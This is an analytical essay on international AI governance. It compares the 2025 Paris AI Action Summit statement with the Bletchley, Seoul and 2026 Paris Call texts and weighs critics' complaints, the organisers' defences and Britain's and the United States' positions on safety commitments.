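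The most recent attempt is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, a separate text with a similar name. In the Dutch government's version, titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format.

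The Paris Call covers most of the dangers that the 2025 statement omitted, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and loss of control. Developers commit to having a way to shut down the models they control. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no common risk limits. The Call refers to the companies' Seoul commitments but not to the ministers' promise on thresholds.

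Two and a half years after Seoul, the governments that planned a joint proposal on severe-risk thresholds do not appear to have published one. This was partly because experts still disagreed about how to set thresholds. But the signatories of the Paris statement also gave up the obvious opportunity to keep governments working on the subject when they left it out.

### The critics

Several experts commented in Transformer on the leaked draft. Andrea Miotti, executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and complained that it ignored superintelligent AI. Bradley objected to the lack of technical research and government testing. An anonymous expert wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI means AI with roughly human abilities across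 most intellectual work.

Their criticism also applies to the published statement, since the safety paragraph did not change. Miotti's complaint is slightly exaggerated, because the UN panel is an action that could help governments understand AI risks. Bradley's is accurate. The statement comes closest to mentioning testing with the word "audit" in the list of the platform's activities, and that word does not refer to government tests or dangerous capabilities.

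In line with this kind of criticism, the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign. It argued that a weak text could be worse than none, and Tegmark called "appeasing words that lack substance" a step backwards for international cooperation. The argument is strongest if signing lets governments claim progress on safety that they have not made. But refusing to sign did not get any country a stronger text, and no published evidence shows that the institute's appeal influenced Britain or the United States.

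Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the whole summit a "missed opportunity". In Anthropic's statement on the summit, he said governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI, including through outside evaluators. The Seoul ministers had already agreed to promote outside evaluations, so on this point Amodei was asking governments to continue their own work. His other two complaints, about the need to keep democracies ahead in AI and prepare for economic disruption, were not about safety in this sense.

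The statement also did not satisfy people who worry more about existing harms. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told Davies that it did not "adequately speak to the sort of real-world risks and harms". The Ada Lovelace Institute found no tools in it to hold technology companies "accountable for harms", according to UKTN (2025).

At Bletchley, governments listed privacy, fairness and bias mitigation among the issues to address. None of these terms appears in the Paris statement, so its drafters did not simply replace remote dangers with present ones.

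### The case for the statement

In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the statement's move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and work. They doubted that safety should be the main heading for AI regulation.

The ethicists are right that the Paris signatories paid more attention to some of these subjects, especially work. But the signatories mostly promised to study them, so people who share the ethicists' priorities did not gain much either. The drafters also did not have to choose between these subjects and safety, since the Seoul ministers had covered weapons, deceptive models, energy use and access for developing countries in a single text.

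Nicolas Moës, who runs The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, called the draft's energy observatory an "important step forward" and its Public Interest AI Platform "promising". But he also wanted stronger international efforts against "systemic risks and group-based harms", so his praise did not extend to the safety paragraph. Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they similarly credited the summit with putting AI's own sustainability on the international agenda.

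The organisers' more direct defence was that the omitted dangers were not real. On this view, governments had no reason to promise tests for them. Bouverot, who had called catastrophic risks "science fiction", also said there was "no evidence" for them, according to Transformer. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", as Campos and Touzet recall in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

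Scientists had reviewed the evidence at the governments' request in the International AI Safety Report, which came out shortly before the summit. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes it as the work of 100 independent experts, backed by 30 countries, the OECD, the UN and the EU. Amodei wrote that it highlighted the potential for AI to contribute to "catastrophic misuse risks" or a loss of control.

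The International AI Safety Report could not prove that a catastrophe would happen, but it made the claim that there was no evidence of such a risk hard to defend. It was published before the Paris summit, as the Seoul ministers had hoped, although their hope about thresholds was not met. The Paris statement does not mention the report.

The dismissal is also too broad. Testers don't need to believe anything about superintelligence to investigate whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

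The French government later changed its tone. When Macron hosted the talks on the Paris Call in November 2026, he warned that AI's rapid advance brought "real risks to our collective security", as Stanciuc reports. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists misalignment among the risks to address.

A better defence of the 2025 summit is the amount of safety work that went on outside the statement. According to CSIS, the summit had about 100 side events, some of them about losing control of frontier AI. Countries could sign the statement and continue this work, and signing did not withdraw any earlier endorsement of the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

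But much of this work happened despite the organisers. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls in a RUSI commentary that participants hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around Paris, while discussion of the safety report took place in a "back room". Campos and Touzet add that the official programme had no follow-up from the companies that promised frameworks in Seoul. The side events showed continued interest in safety, but they could not commit governments to anything.

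### Britain's complaint about national security

Downing Street complained that the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The statement does not address them at all. The words "security" and "cyber" do not appear in it, and "secure" appears only in two long lists of adjectives.

One possible objection is that the statement, like the earlier summits, covers only civil AI, so Britain could not expect a passage on military uses.

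Civil AI systems can also threaten national security, for example if a terrorist group uses a commercial model to plan a chemical attack. The Seoul ministerial statement covered this danger and cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, as well as UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. The Paris statement could have repeated this passage without addressing military uses. Of the 58 states that signed in Paris, 21 had already agreed to the Seoul passage nine months earlier.

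Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts contain the phrase "national security", so the British government had accepted less direct wording before. But the Paris statement left out risks that the earlier texts had covered, including cybersecurity, biological weapons and models that escape human oversight.

The complaint also fits British policy at the time. When asked about upsetting France, the prime minister's spokesman said safety had to be "baked into AI from the outset" and mentioned the AI Safety Institute, according to the Times report that Storyfa copied. Days after the summit, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. RUSI quotes Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

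Campos and Touzet thought Britain's refusal to sign could show that it was willing "to defend the Bletchley legacy". Tasioulas and colleagues saw the refusal partly as a preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. The wording supports Campos and Touzet more, because the statement contains hardly any precautions that a government could find excessive, and Britain complained that it had too little on security.

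This does not prove that the missing content was decisive. One sentence recalling the Seoul ministers' concern about weapons would have answered much of the complaint, and nobody has said publicly whether British officials proposed one. Britain also signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, although that text has little on security.

Britain's signature on the Paris Call is more consistent with its complaint about the 2025 statement. Prime Minister Burnham joined Macron's discussion on 9 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, not including Britain, but remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch government lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Britain was therefore willing to sign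 a French-led text that dealt with cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, though under a different prime minister and when AI was much more capable.

### Whether the lack of safety content put off the United States

Tegmark's explanation fits the United States much less well. Vance told the other leaders that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and CSIS thought he clearly agreed with Macron's shift away from risks and towards opportunity and investment. If the United States did demand that the statement leave out existential risk, as reported, the omission should have made the statement more acceptable to Washington.

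A weaker version of the argument is that American officials might have accepted language they disliked in return for something useful on security risks, which the statement did not offer. The Trump administration did care about some of these risks, as the tests of frontier models in its later Action Plan show. But no press account says that American officials complained about this omission.

The Paris Call gives some idea of what might have happened if the summit statement had been stronger on safety. It contains detailed safety commitments and does not use the words "inclusive", "sustainable" or "gender". Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States is not on the list of signatories.

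The signatories of the Paris Call also want "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, which is much closer to regulation than anything in the 2025 statement. The United States did not sign in November 2026, even though the Call added safety commitments and removed the disputed adjectives. It may have objected to this demand, or it may not have decided yet.
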